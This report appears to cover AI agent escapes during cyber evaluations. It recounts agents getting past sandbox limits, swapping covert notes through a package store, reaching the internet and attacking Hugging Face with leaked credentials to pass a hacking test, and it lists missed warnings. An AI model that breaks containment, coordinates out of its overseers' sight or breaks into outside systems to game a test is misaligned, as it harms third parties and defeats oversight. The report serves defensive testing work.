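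In May, agents started leaving notes for each other in the store, and by the end of the month some had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by exploiting further flaws and using credentials that other people had accidentally published. The agents were looking for material that would help them pass a hacking evaluation.

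METR's independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The runs were therefore no longer independent. Once one agent had found a way out, others could read about it, so the number of violations could grow much faster than a per-run rate from testing would suggest.

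OpenAI received several warnings before it understood what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Monitoring flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
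| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package store | Staff found that agents had administrator access, rebuilt the store and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The repair in early July removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaws staff had found. But agents could still reach the store, and the store could still reach the internet. By 8 July the agents had got out again in a different way. Also removing either connection would have kept them in, even if there were flaws nobody knew about.

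The account of the early warnings comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI has since removed the store from this research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation. It also monitors the reasoning models write as they work. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This reverses the decision of 27 June to continue the evaluation while staff were still working out what the activity meant.

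OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it had improved the monitors with hindsight, specifically to catch this kind of behaviour, so they may do less well against new kinds of failure.

According to the same account, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents therefore seem most likely to try to get around their restrictions when they are stuck. A test set should include tasks that the agent cannot complete with its permissions, and the tester should record whether it stops, asks for help or looks for a way around the restrictions.

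Test results also depend on the configuration. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, agents attempted to compromise the infrastructure less than one-hundredth as often when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A good result for the finished product is therefore weak evidence that the same model will behave safely in a research environment, where developers often switch those safeguards off.

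### Recurring faults

The incidents differ in how the agents got out, but they share a few faults that a tester can look for:

| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong configuration | Anthropic's test environments had internet access | Try to connect out from inside before every evaluation |
| Shared channel | OpenAI's agents left each other notes in the package store | Leave a marker as one agent and look for it as another |
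| Indirect route | The package store could reach the internet | List what each permitted service can reach, and test those connections too |
| Permission that outlives its purpose | Old credentials still worked | Try every credential again after the task or incident that used it |

Old credentials caused problems more than once. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package store. The earlier agents had run on a different model.

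The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access while testing it on a simulated network. According to OpenAI, the model reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside services. Nobody had specified how the agents were allowed to use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. A permission to use the internet "for the task" is too vague for an enforcement point to check, so the designer has to list the permitted destinations and actions.

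Most of these checks can be automated, and they need to run often. According to OpenAI's technical report, security gaps frequently come from several unrelated changes made over days or weeks, none of which looks dangerous to the person making it. The company is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly. Such a testing agent also needs strict limits, because its job is to find ways out.

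Developers should also turn new failures into tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions before restoring limited access. This order makes sense because a company needs a test based on the failure to check whether its fix worked before it resumes.
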